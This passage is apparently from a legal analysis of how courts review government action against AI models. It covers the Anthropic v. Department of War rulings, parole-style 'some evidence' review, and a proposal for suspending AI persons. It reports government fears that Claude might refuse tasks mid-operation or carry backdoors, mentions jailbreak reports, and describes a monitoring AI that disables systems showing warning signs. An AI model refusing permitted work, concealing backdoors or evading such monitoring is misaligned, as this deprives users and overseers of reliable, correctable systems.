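The main AI case of this kind is the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It concerns what the military buys, not what a developer may release to the public. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first leading developer to run its models on classified government networks, according to a National Law Review summary of the case.

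In September 2025 the department began to insist that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reported from the company's court papers. In such warfare, a system could identify a target and fire on it without a human decision. In a 9 January 2026 memo, Hegseth told senior officials that the department must use models whose usage policies do not limit lawful military applications. The two sides then argued over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas.

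On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic on social media. According to the opening of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), over the next few days they ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

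On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers military procurement and refers to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person". Challenges to the two designations go to different courts. In August the California court set aside the section 3252 designation, while the challenge to the section 4713 designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

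Section 4713 lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier only after finding in writing that national security requires it and that no less intrusive way of reducing the supply-chain risk is reasonably available. The supplier must normally get notice and a chance to respond first, but the agency can delay both if an urgent security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth made all of these findings, including urgency. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from department systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in work for the department, though contractors could still use Claude for other clients.

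Unlike the export statute, this Act expressly provides for court review. Anthropic petitioned on the grounds that the exclusion was unconstitutional, arbitrary, unsupported by the administrative record, contrary to required procedures and beyond the Secretary's authority. The judges therefore had all the authority they needed to examine the government's evidence closely.

### The emergency ruling in April

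Anthropic first asked for a stay, which would have suspended the exclusion during the case. A stay depends on how likely the challenger is to win, whether it will suffer harm that no later ruling can repair, and where the public interest lies. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit denied the stay without deciding whether Anthropic was likely to win. The judges called the legal questions novel and difficult, and said they had found no precedent that helped much.

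The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost revenue from the government even if it won. But they saw the harm as mainly financial and fairly contained. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers, and the publicity had pushed the company's app up the download charts. The judges weighed this harm against the burden of making the military keep an unwanted supplier of critical AI services during an active conflict. They cited Trump v. Hawaii for the principle that courts do not lightly override the department's security judgments.

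The ruling is therefore weak authority on whether the exclusion was lawful. It shows how much deference can matter before a court has examined any evidence, since the judges accepted the government's account of the military stakes more or less as given. But they sped up the case and ordered both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, a question a court can investigate without military expertise.

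### What "manipulate" means

On 25 September the same three judges ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas also wrote the textile-mill decision on export controls.

The case depended mainly on the Act's definition of supply-chain risk. That definition covers the danger that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic, which openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, argued that the definition requires bad intent, which Hegseth had not found.

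According to passages quoted in Anthropic's later petition, Katsas read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control. On that reading, whether a supplier manipulates a product depends only on what it does to the product, regardless of motive. He also reasoned that the word "adversary" in section 3252 suggests hostility, whereas Congress chose "any person" for section 4713. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes passages in which he accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but described its manipulation of Claude as a "certainty".

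Henderson would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts. She relied on the familiar rule that a general term at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific terms before it, which here include sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. On her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and was not thinking of an American company openly building safety limits into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported her warning that a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states that she argued Anthropic did fall within the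 definition. This is almost certainly an error, since it contradicts her quoted words and would put her on the majority's side of the main issue.

Katsas's comparison of the two statutes supports the government's position. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it did not require malice throughout. But Henderson seems to have the better argument about the definition as a whole. Every supplier arranges and controls the design of its own product, so if that is all "manipulate" means, the first half of the definition excludes almost nobody. The second half still requires some effect on how the product works, but software easily meets that requirement. The National Law Review points out that a company able to cut off customers who do not pay, or to send out updates, could qualify as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier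 (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

This part of the ruling interprets the law, so it does not depend on the Secretary's expertise. After Loper Bright, the judges had to find the best reading of the statute themselves. Their reading also made the government's factual case much easier to prove. If the statute requires only that a supplier deliberately limits what its product does, Anthropic's own description of its training is enough to prove that. If the statute requires subversion or deception, the government loses because Hegseth made no finding of malice, and the judges do not need to decide how dangerous a refusal would be.

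### Where the majority deferred on the facts

The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk to national security. In the opinion's introduction, Katsas lists Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into the model, the times those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the argument over the overseas operation. On that basis, he accepted that the department could reasonably fear a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed.

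These facts make it certain that Claude will refuse some requests, but they do not establish how likely it is to refuse during an operation or whether it would do so without warning. On those questions, the judges largely accepted the department's forecast. The same introduction mentions no test of how often Claude refuses military tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the problems behind the past refusals. The government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in place. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

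Deference in Humanitarian Law Project rested partly on how hard it is to learn what a foreign terrorist group does with the help it receives. The department had no such difficulty with Claude, because it was running the model on its own networks and could have given it a few thousand realistic military tasks and counted the refusals. But the department also worried about what Anthropic might train the next version to refuse, which such a test could not settle because it depends on people's future choices, much as the risk in Egan did. A judge is less able to assess that risk, and the department had some reason for distrust after months of argument. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US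 Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available mixes law and fact. Anthropic argued that the designation branded it a threat to national security and so did more damage than an ordinary decision to end its contracts. The majority doubted this. It noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion, and reasoned that the department would have stigmatised the company just as much by giving the same security reasons for ending a contract. The valuation is poor evidence that the designation did little damage, because investors might have valued the company even more highly without it.

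The majority's better reason for accepting Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" was that the alternative, examining Claude's uses system by system, would have involved delay, cost and uncertainty. A court applying State Farm might well have accepted that explanation too. Ending only Anthropic's own contracts would also have left other contractors free to build Claude into the systems they supply. Still, a system-by-system review would have distinguished a tool that helps select targets from, say, one that summarises maintenance reports, to which the fear that a weapon might not fire has little relevance.

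If the definition of risk is as broad as the majority held, these two findings, necessity and the lack of a less intrusive alternative, are the main protection left for an ordinary supplier. Both involve predictions about security, which judges are least willing to overturn. The broad definition and this deference together explain why National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* predicts that agencies will be able to use the Act against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

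### Notice, and the claim of retaliation

Anthropic got no hearing before the exclusion took effect. The majority held that due process did not require one, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly and gave the company a fair chance to object afterwards. The department considered Anthropic's objections and confirmed its decision on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court joined it to the first.

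The claim of urgency has obvious weaknesses. The department had been negotiating over the restrictions since September, and it gave itself up to 180 days to stop using Claude. Anthropic pointed out early in the case that the department wanted the company to keep supplying the model while forbidding contractors to use it. The government would probably answer that pulling software out of military systems overnight could itself cause an accident. That is fair, but it explains the slow removal better than it explains the lack of a hearing.

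According to Anthropic's petition, the majority also treated any failure to follow the statute's procedures as harmless, because earlier process "would not have affected" the Secretary's decision. That reasoning favors officials who have already made up their minds, because the more determined a Secretary is to exclude a company, the easier it is to say that a hearing would have changed nothing.

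Anthropic also claimed that the department had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", the kind of statements challengers use to prove pretext. The majority agreed that the company's advocacy was protected but found that it had not caused the exclusion. The department had tolerated the advocacy for years and had kept seeking Anthropic's business even after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. It acted when Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential.

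This finding about cause was drawn from the record and did not formally require deference. The timing supports it. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits explains why the department wanted another supplier, but it explains less well why the February orders covered contractors' purely civilian business. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower exclusion under section 4713, whereas the California judge reviewed the broader measures and found unlawful retaliation.

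Katsas said that an overly restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation, while an unrestricted one might hallucinate a target. He concluded that the President and the Secretary should choose between these risks. Few people would want three judges to decide how the military should balance them. But Katsas's conclusion assumes that Congress gave the Secretary this power over this kind of supplier, which Henderson disputed.

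### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority had ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation.

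The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept because the panel itself had called the questions novel and difficult. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would grant it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a prediction. If the full court takes the case, it will normally vacate the panel's judgment, but until then the exclusion stands.

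### From purchasing to public release

The ruling does not give agencies power over the public release of AI models. Section 4713 covers what agencies buy and what contractors use when working for them, and Anthropic remained free to sell Claude to everyone else. To defend a ban on releasing a model, the government would need another statute and would have to persuade a court that the reasons for deference still apply.

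Some of the reasons for deference in Department of the Navy v. Egan clearly do not apply when the government restricts a model's public release. The military has to rely on what it buys, and no company has a right to its business, just as Egan had no right to a security clearance. But a developer that releases a model to the public is not asking the government for anything. The commander-in-chief argument is also much weaker when a civilian regulator decides what Americans may use at home, although it regains some force if the regulator is concerned about a foreign military.

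The argument for deferring to official predictions of harm applies better to AI. A regulator that fears a model will help someone build a weapon cannot wait until the weapon exists, and Humanitarian Law Project shows that the Supreme Court will accept a preventive judgment even when it makes private citizens' speech a crime. The case is therefore a more useful precedent for the government than the Anthropic ruling. But the government would have a much weaker claim to deference if it relied on a letter from one official about one model. The statute in Humanitarian Law Project dealt with help to foreign groups that officials had already listed as terrorist, Congress itself had judged such help dangerous, and the activists remained free to speak independently of the groups.

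The evidence would also be different. The Pentagon feared that Claude would do too little, and Anthropic openly says it trains the model to refuse. A regulator considering a release ban fears that a model will do too much, which the developer will usually deny. Developers sometimes publish worrying results from their own safety tests, and a regulator could use those much as Katsas used Anthropic's admission. Without such results, the regulator would have to produce its own evidence.

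A release ban would also change the balance of harms from the April order, in which the judges described a fairly contained financial loss to one company. A ban would hurt customers too, as the Fable 5 shutdown did, so a court would have to weigh their interests as well as the developer's revenue. The government would reply that the danger to the public is also greater, and a judge deciding within days might well give it the benefit of the doubt.

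The majority's procedural reasoning would help the government defend a law like the proposed FRONTIER Act, under which the hearing would come only after a provisional order. Its harmless-error reasoning would be harder to reuse. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about a contract term, which a hearing could not have resolved. But a developer might change the outcome by showing that the testers used an outdated version of its model, so a court could not safely assume that a missing hearing made no difference.

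In the earlier example of the refused model, this deference would help the regulator defend its choice between the two conflicting tests, because that choice depends on predicting what attackers will do. It would not help the regulator explain why another model with the same failure rate is still on sale, because the regulator has already measured that rate.

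## The case for asking only for "some evidence", as in parole

Even when judges defer to officials' predictions, they usually read the whole file and ask whether the officials explained their reasoning. The "some evidence" test in prison law is less demanding. It requires only one reliable piece of supporting evidence, so the 200-attempt report alone would be enough to keep the model in the earlier example off the market.

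No court appears to have used this test for an AI system. The nearest thing to a parole comparison is in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), which mentions prison review boards as one template for reviewing future AI systems that the law treats as persons. The paper does not propose the "some evidence" test, and it is not about decisions to refuse commercial models. This section constructs the argument for applying the test to those decisions, and the comparison between a prisoner and a model, from the prison and parole cases.

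### Where the rule came from

In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), Nebraska prisoners challenged their parole board's procedures. The US Supreme Court reasoned that a trial establishes what someone did, whereas a parole board largely makes a subjective forecast of what someone will do. It also distinguished between taking away freedom a person has and refusing freedom a person wants. Nebraska's statute gave prisoners an expectation of release that the Constitution protected, because the board had to grant parole unless it found one of several listed reasons against it. But the board only had to hear the prisoner and, if it refused parole, say why, without identifying the evidence behind the refusal.

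Six years later, in *Superintendent v. Hill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court did ask for evidence, in a case about taking away good-time credits. These credits shorten the sentences of prisoners who obey the rules. A guard at a Massachusetts prison heard a commotion and opened a door onto a fenced walkway. He found an inmate with a bleeding mouth and a swollen eye, and saw three others jogging away. The injured man stated in writing that they had not hurt him. A disciplinary board still found two of the three, Gerald Hill and Joseph Crawford, guilty of taking part in an assault and revoked some of their credits.

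The Massachusetts courts restored the credits because nothing showed which of the three had hit the man. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that due process requires only some evidence that could support the board's conclusion, and that a judge need not examine the entire record, assess the witnesses or weigh the evidence. The justices conceded that the evidence in this case might be called "meager". They accepted it mainly because prison officials often have to act quickly in a tense setting. They added that losing credits is not comparable to a criminal conviction, and that boards already had to write down the evidence they relied on, so the rule would add little to their work. All nine justices joined the part of the opinion that set out the test, though three thought the Court itself should not have applied it to the facts.

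The Supreme Court of California adopted the "some evidence" test for parole in *In re Rosenkrantz* (2002). State law told the parole board to grant release unless public safety required longer imprisonment, and it let the governor overrule the board in murder cases. The governor argued that judges could check only whether officials had followed the right procedure. The court disagreed, because officials could then recite the correct factors without any basis in fact. But it required very little evidence. In passages that the same court later quoted in *In re Lawrence* (2008), it said that a refusal could stand even if a judge thought the evidence for release far outweighed the evidence against. If the board's refusal had no factual basis, the judge would tell the board to decide again.

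Federal courts then began to overturn California parole refusals for lack of evidence, until the US Supreme Court stopped them in *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011). The justices held that the "some evidence" rule came from California law, and that the federal Constitution gave these prisoners only what *Greenholtz* had described, a chance to speak and a statement of reasons.

Federal due process requires some evidence when officials revoke good-time credits that a prisoner has earned, but not when they refuse parole. An order to withdraw a model from sale resembles revoking credits. A refusal to approve a new model looks more like refusing parole, but only if the developer needed approval. American developers currently do not need approval to release a model domestically, so a ban takes away a freedom they already have.

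### What the evidence has to support

Sandra Davis Lawrence shot and stabbed her lover's wife in 1971. She fled, gave herself up 11 years later and received a life sentence. In prison she earned a master's degree and had no serious disciplinary record. From 1993, five psychologists concluded in 12 evaluations that she was no longer a significant danger. The parole board found her suitable for release four times, and each time the sitting governor overruled it. In the last reversal, in 2006, Arnold Schwarzenegger wrote that the gravity of the murder was a sufficient reason by itself.

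The Supreme Court of California held, by four votes to three, that the evidence had to show that Lawrence was dangerous now. Schwarzenegger would have been right if it only had to show that the murder was vicious. An old crime can be evidence of current danger, but only if something in the prisoner's history or present state of mind shows that the crime is still relevant. The state's Attorney General objected that judges cannot review a prediction because nobody can prove one objectively. The majority replied that officials must base predictions on evidence and not on "a hunch or intuition", and that a judge can check whether the evidence supports the prediction.

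The majority had also seen that, without this requirement, some lower courts asked only whether a crime was worse than the legal minimum for a conviction. Those courts kept upholding refusals, because almost every murder has some aggravating feature. Courts that wanted to free a reformed prisoner mostly ended up describing brutal killings as unexceptional. One described a murder this way even though the prisoner had struck a 76-year-old on the head with a chisel and then shot him twice.

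A successful jailbreak could play the same role in AI cases. Skilled testers with enough time can probably get at least one dangerous answer out of most capable models, so a court that treats any jailbreak as enough evidence will uphold almost every refusal. A court that follows *Lawrence* would ask whether the jailbreak shows that this model, with its current safeguards, poses the danger the statute is meant to prevent.

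The two versions of the test could have produced different results for the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's report of a jailbreak would probably have satisfied *Hill*. Under *Lawrence*, the Commerce Department would have had to connect the report to the danger it named, use by foreign military intelligence. A demonstration that the model could exploit a minor, known software flaw supports that fear only weakly. Once Anthropic had a filter against the reported technique, a judge would also have had to ask whether the report was still evidence of current danger. The government could have replied that a filter leaves the model's abilities in place and that someone may get around it.

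*In re Shaputis*, which the Supreme Court of California decided on the same day, showed how much discretion officials still had. The court upheld the governor's refusal to release Richard Shaputis, who had killed his wife in 1987 after years of violence against her, his first wife and his children. His conduct in prison was excellent, but he still called the shooting an accident, against strong evidence, and psychologists reported that he had little insight into his behaviour. The court held that his account of the shooting and his lack of insight made his past violence relevant to the danger he still posed.

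The Supreme Court of California considered the same prisoner's case again in *In re Shaputis* (2011). At his latest hearing, he was 72 and had had three heart attacks, and the prison system's psychologists had consistently rated him a low risk if he stayed sober. He had refused to be interviewed by the state's psychologist or to discuss the murder with the board, and instead submitted a report from his own expert and a statement that a lawyer had helped him write. A lower court treated these as the only current evidence and found no sign of danger in them. The Supreme Court reinstated the refusal because a prisoner who restricts the board's access to current information cannot complain when it relies on older evidence. It added that the "some evidence" test is more deferential than the substantial evidence test, and that a judge may overturn a refusal only when the evidence about present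 risk supports only one conclusion.

This reasoning would help a regulator if the developer had refused its requests to test a model. The developer could hardly object that the regulator had relied on tests of the previous version. But it would be unfair to apply the same rule to a developer that offered access and got no reply.

The 2011 ruling also lets judges search the whole record for support, including evidence that the board did not mention. Justice Goodwin Liu, in a separate opinion, would have limited them to the evidence officials had actually relied on. The majority's approach favors officials much more than State Farm, under which an agency must defend its decision on the reasons it gave at the time. A regulator that wrote a poor refusal letter could still win because of a test result in an appendix that nobody had discussed.

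Russell, in the *Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law*, doubted that the Lawrence ruling would free many more prisoners. Lawrence was an unusually sympathetic prisoner, and the court had not overturned its earlier decision against Rosenkrantz, who was similarly sympathetic. Officials could no longer refuse parole because of the crime alone, but they found another reason that was easy to assert and hard to disprove. By 2011 the judges themselves noted that "lack of insight" had become an increasingly prominent ground for refusal.

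### The English duty to find out more

English courts do not use the "some evidence" test. They ask whether a decision is rational, in both its reasoning and its result, and whether the decision-maker took reasonable steps to get the information it needed. Lawyers call the duty to take those steps the Tameside duty, after a 1970s case about schools. Hill imposes no such duty and allows a prison board to rely on whatever evidence it has.

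In *R (DSD) v Parole Board* (2018), the court enforced the duty by setting aside a release decision that it did not find irrational on the material before the board. The Parole Board had directed the release of John Worboys, a London taxi driver convicted of drugging and attacking women passengers, and two of his victims challenged the decision. The court held that the board should have inquired further into his offending, including allegations that had never gone to trial, and used what it learned to test his account. The board reconsidered the case and refused to release him. In 2019 he admitted offences against four more women.

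A minister made a similar argument in *Secretary of State for Justice v Parole Board for England and Wales* (High Court of Justice, 2026) and lost. Reginald Zenshen had murdered a stranger in 1990. In October 2025 the board directed his release, as two offender managers and a psychologist had recommended. Five weeks later his employer caught him trying to steal about £30 worth of toiletries and toys, although he had about £6,000 in savings. He could not explain why. The Justice Secretary asked the board to cancel the release, and it refused. Zenshen left prison in March 2026.

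The minister argued that the board should have investigated the motive for the theft, perhaps by asking the psychologist for a new assessment. Mrs Justice Eady accepted on 9 June that the theft raised real questions. But she held that the board was responsible for deciding how much to investigate the new information, and that a court should intervene only if the board's decision was irrational. The board had considered the theft, and the manager who would supervise Zenshen had said that it did not indicate a higher risk of harm.

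Eady contrasted this with the 2025 case of Umar Jones, in which nobody had established the basic facts. The board had cancelled Jones's release because of seven short summaries of security intelligence, which he denied. It never considered whether they were reliable. A deputy High Court judge ruled that it had to, and that it could easily have asked how the authorities rated the intelligence. Most of the items turned out to be rated "low".

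The Jones ruling suggests a modest way to handle secret evidence about AI. If officials say that an intercepted message shows a foreign service planning to misuse a model, a judge can ask how reliable they consider the message without learning who intercepted it. The duty to inquire could also be more useful for AI than for parole, because the missing information is often easy to get. The regulator in the earlier example, which had conflicting results from two tests, could have asked each team to repeat the other's method before refusing.

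Parliament has now allowed a fuller review of some decisions to release prisoners. Since 31 December 2025 the Justice Secretary has been able to send these decisions, including those for murderers serving life, to the High Court, which decides for itself whether the public still needs protection. Prisoners cannot use this power to challenge a refusal. A similar law for AI would let security officials ask a judge to reconsider a regulator's approval from scratch, but a developer whose model the regulator had refused would get only the lighter review.

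### Why the test might suit AI

A decision to refuse a model is also a forecast. The regulator has test results and some idea of who might use the model, and two competent people may interpret that evidence differently. A judge has no particular skill at choosing between their interpretations. Supporters of unreviewable export controls also point out that a wrong release may be irreversible. The regulator may have only days to decide, and a similar time pressure was one of the reasons for accepting thin evidence in *Hill*.

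Supporters could add that if a modicum of evidence is enough to keep someone in prison, it seems odd to require more before the government stops a company from selling software. The test would also prevent some abuses, because officials would have to put at least one reliable item in the record and, on the Lawrence version, show how it bears on present danger. For export orders, "some evidence" would be stricter than the present law, under which a court hearing an ultra vires claim barely looks at the facts.

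The argument from irreversible harm supports a low standard of proof, but not necessarily a low standard of review. Suppose that wrongly releasing a model would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly refusing it. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, officials minimise expected harm by refusing when 99*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1%. Congress could write a threshold that low into a statute, and a judge could still examine closely whether the evidence shows a risk above 1%.

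A judge who looks only for some evidence would not notice if officials had badly overestimated the risk. Supporters of this standard therefore need a separate reason to think that judges would make such estimates worse or take too long to check them. The expertise and speed arguments offer one, but how convincing they are depends on how similar a model is to a prisoner.

### How far a model resembles a prisoner

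Courts accept thin evidence in prison cases partly because the prosecution has already proved the prisoner guilty beyond reasonable doubt, and the sentence already authorises the imprisonment. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed that prison discipline deals with people lawfully confined for crimes. A developer may have broken no law, and nobody has proved anything against its model. Under a "some evidence" rule, the developer might never get the demanding examination of the facts that the prisoner has already had. This weakens the argument that developers deserve less protection than prisoners because physical freedom matters far more than a company's revenue. A refusal also affects people outside the dispute. The shutdown of Fable 5, for example, left cybersecurity defenders without access to it.

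Light review is easier to accept if another decision will follow soon. Shaputis had parole hearings in 1997, 2002, 2004, 2006 and 2009. A developer could reapply much faster, perhaps within weeks, and a better safeguard is easier to demonstrate than a better character. But a developer can also lose most of what it was asking for through delay, because competitors may overtake its model in the meantime. Further hearings did not help Lawrence much, because successive governors kept citing a murder she could not undo. Repeated hearings protect an applicant only if officials must address what has changed since the last one.

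The comparison is least convincing on copying and recall. A released prisoner is one person, whom the authorities can supervise. Zenshen lives in approved accommodation under licence conditions, and the minister can recall him to prison. A model that runs on its developer's servers can serve a vast number of people at once, but the developer can shut it down very quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. If a developer publishes a model's weights, however, nobody can retrieve the downloaded copies. The argument from irreversible harm is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, although shutting down a hosted model cannot undo an attack it has already helped with.

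Prisons also reduce this uncertainty in a way that AI regulators could copy. Before the board decided Zenshen's case, he had spent about 18 months on temporary release, first with an escort and then without one, and had held jobs outside prison. A developer that first gives a model to a small group of partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, can gather similar evidence before a wider launch. A regulator that refuses even a limited release prevents anyone from collecting that evidence.

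A parole board cannot release a prisoner a thousand times to count how often he reoffends, but a regulator can run the same model thousands of times, change one condition and let the developer repeat the test. In Greenholtz and Hill, the Supreme Court accepted thin evidence because the decision was a subjective forecast or because officials had no time to get more. Neither reason is convincing when the missing test would take an afternoon. Tests can still mislead, since a model may behave differently with real users, just as a prisoner may behave well only until release. A judge can ask officials to explain how much weight a test deserves given that risk.

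Unless adjusted, the California rule would also exclude some useful evidence about models. Under *Lawrence*, judges should not compare a prisoner's crime with other murders, because other people's crimes reveal very little about whether this prisoner is dangerous. But comparing a model with existing products can help measure its danger. If an attacker can already get the same instructions from a product on sale, the new model may add little risk.

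### How often refusals are wrong

Officials hear about a wrong release when the freed prisoner commits a crime and the newspapers report it, but they rarely hear about a wrong refusal. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus tried to measure wrong refusals by the New York parole board. Judges there interfere only if a refusal shows "irrationality bordering on impropriety", which is another very deferential test.

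They used machine learning to predict the risk that a person released between 2012 and 2015 would be arrested within three years, either for any offence or for a violent felony. They then ranked prisoners by predicted risk and estimated what would have happened if the board had released the lowest-risk prisoners first. On their conservative estimate, the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, either overall or for violent felonies. It could have eliminated racial disparities in release rates at the same time.

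The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what refused prisoners would have done if the board had released them. Laqueur and Copus partly dealt with this by checking their predictions against people whom the board had refused but who later left prison when their sentences ended. Those people, however, were older by then and had spent longer in prison. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. Some refusals may not have been mistaken forecasts, because New York's board may also consider whether release would make the crime seem less serious.

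The study shows that an experienced board can refuse many low-risk people for years while courts rarely intervene. It does not show that light review caused the errors, because it did not compare New York with a place where judges review parole decisions more closely. An AI regulator would have the same incentive to avoid visible mistakes. It would probably have too few cases for a similar study, but it could test refused models under controlled conditions to see whether its fears were justified.

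### Reviewing a suspended AI system

Alexander and Simon start instead from the interests of the AI system itself. They ask what US law should do if a future system met demanding criteria for personhood, which might include reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity and a reliable commitment to moral principles. They do not claim that current models have rights or recommend building models that would. They suggest that a system that met the criteria would have a right to continue existing. Their main claim is that the government could still switch off such a system to protect people, as long as it did not destroy the system.

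If the government preserves a suspended system's weights and current state, it can start the same system again later. Suspension then restricts the system's liberty but does not end its existence. Alexander and Simon compare this to dreamless sleep. Permanent deletion would be more like execution and would need a much stronger justification.

In their proposal, a trusted monitoring AI without legal personhood watches for published warning signs and temporarily disables a system that shows them. A board of humans and AI persons then decides whether to restore the system or keep it suspended. The system could take part in the hearing inside a secure virtual environment or have an agent it had chosen in advance represent it. It could appeal, and the board would review the suspension at regular intervals. The proposal acknowledges that acting on a predicted danger may be the most controversial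 part of the scheme.

Prison review boards are only one of their models, alongside quarantine and the compulsory treatment of people with mental illness. They note that US law requires clear and convincing evidence, far more than "some evidence", before the state commits someone for such treatment. They also suggest that the government should perhaps have to justify each continued suspension, because a suspension nobody ever lifts amounts to deletion. It might have to review new alignment techniques (methods for making an AI system behave as intended) and show that none would solve the problem without damaging the system's autonomy.

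That reasoning does not depend entirely on AI rights. On Alexander and Simon's account, a system experiences nothing while suspended, but the company selling it loses sales and may lose the market. Congress could use the same idea for the renewable 90-day orders in the proposed FRONTIER Act. Officials might need only some evidence to stop a model for the first few days. To renew the order, they would have to test the developer's latest safeguards and show that the danger remained.

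## The case for judging the decision on the agency's record

Unlike the "some evidence" test, ordinary review under the APA holds officials to the reasons they gave when they decided. Supporters want it to cover security decisions too. They would leave policy to the agency, so a judge would not choose the military's suppliers or decide how much risk from an AI model is acceptable. But a judge can see without expertise in warfare or computing that a file contains no evidence, that a reason first appeared during the lawsuit, or that the official explanation does not match what officials were doing at the time.

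The main AI ruling on this side is Judge Rita Lin's decision of 27 August 2026 in the second of Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Like the D.C. Circuit case, it concerns government purchasing, not public release. Anthropic challenged Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February and the section 3252 designation of 3 March. Lin held all three unlawful, though she accepted that the department could stop buying Claude whenever it liked. She granted summary judgment, a decision without a trial, because she saw no real dispute about the important facts.

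### Reasons that arrive too late

The rule against late reasons, which the US Supreme Court applied to government lawyers in *State Farm*, goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). It also limits what officials can add. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the department had ended a programme that gave protection from deportation to many immigrants who had arrived as children. Nine months later, a new secretary gave further reasons in a second memo, but the Court refused to consider them. An agency can explain its original reasons more fully, but it must make a new decision if it wants to rely on new ones.

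Without this rule, a developer would have to answer a case that kept changing, and nobody could tell whether the danger described in court had anything to do with the decision. The rule also gives officials a reason to test a model before they act against it. However, a regulator may ban a model on weak evidence and find strong evidence a week later, too late to use it to defend the first order. A well-prepared agency could deal with this quickly, because it is free to sign a new order as soon as it has the evidence.

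### The four-page memo

Almost everything the government relied on came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote it on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Trump and Hegseth had announced their orders on Friday 27 February, so two of the three measures came before the memo meant to justify them. The record contained one earlier report, which a vendor prepared on 26 February, after Hegseth had threatened the designation. Lin found no evidence in the report of the risks Hegseth later cited.

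Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that a "black box" controlled by a hostile company might contain backdoors. It said the danger had grown during the contract talks, as Anthropic insisted on limits that went beyond the law, asked for an approval role in operations, became hostile in the press and questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

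The record contained very little to support this, and no explanation of how Anthropic could reach a model running on military systems. Michael later said the "approval role" referred to a December meeting where Anthropic said officials would have to call the company for an exception to one of its limits. A commander might reasonably object to making such a call, but the limit was only a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The questioning consisted of a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

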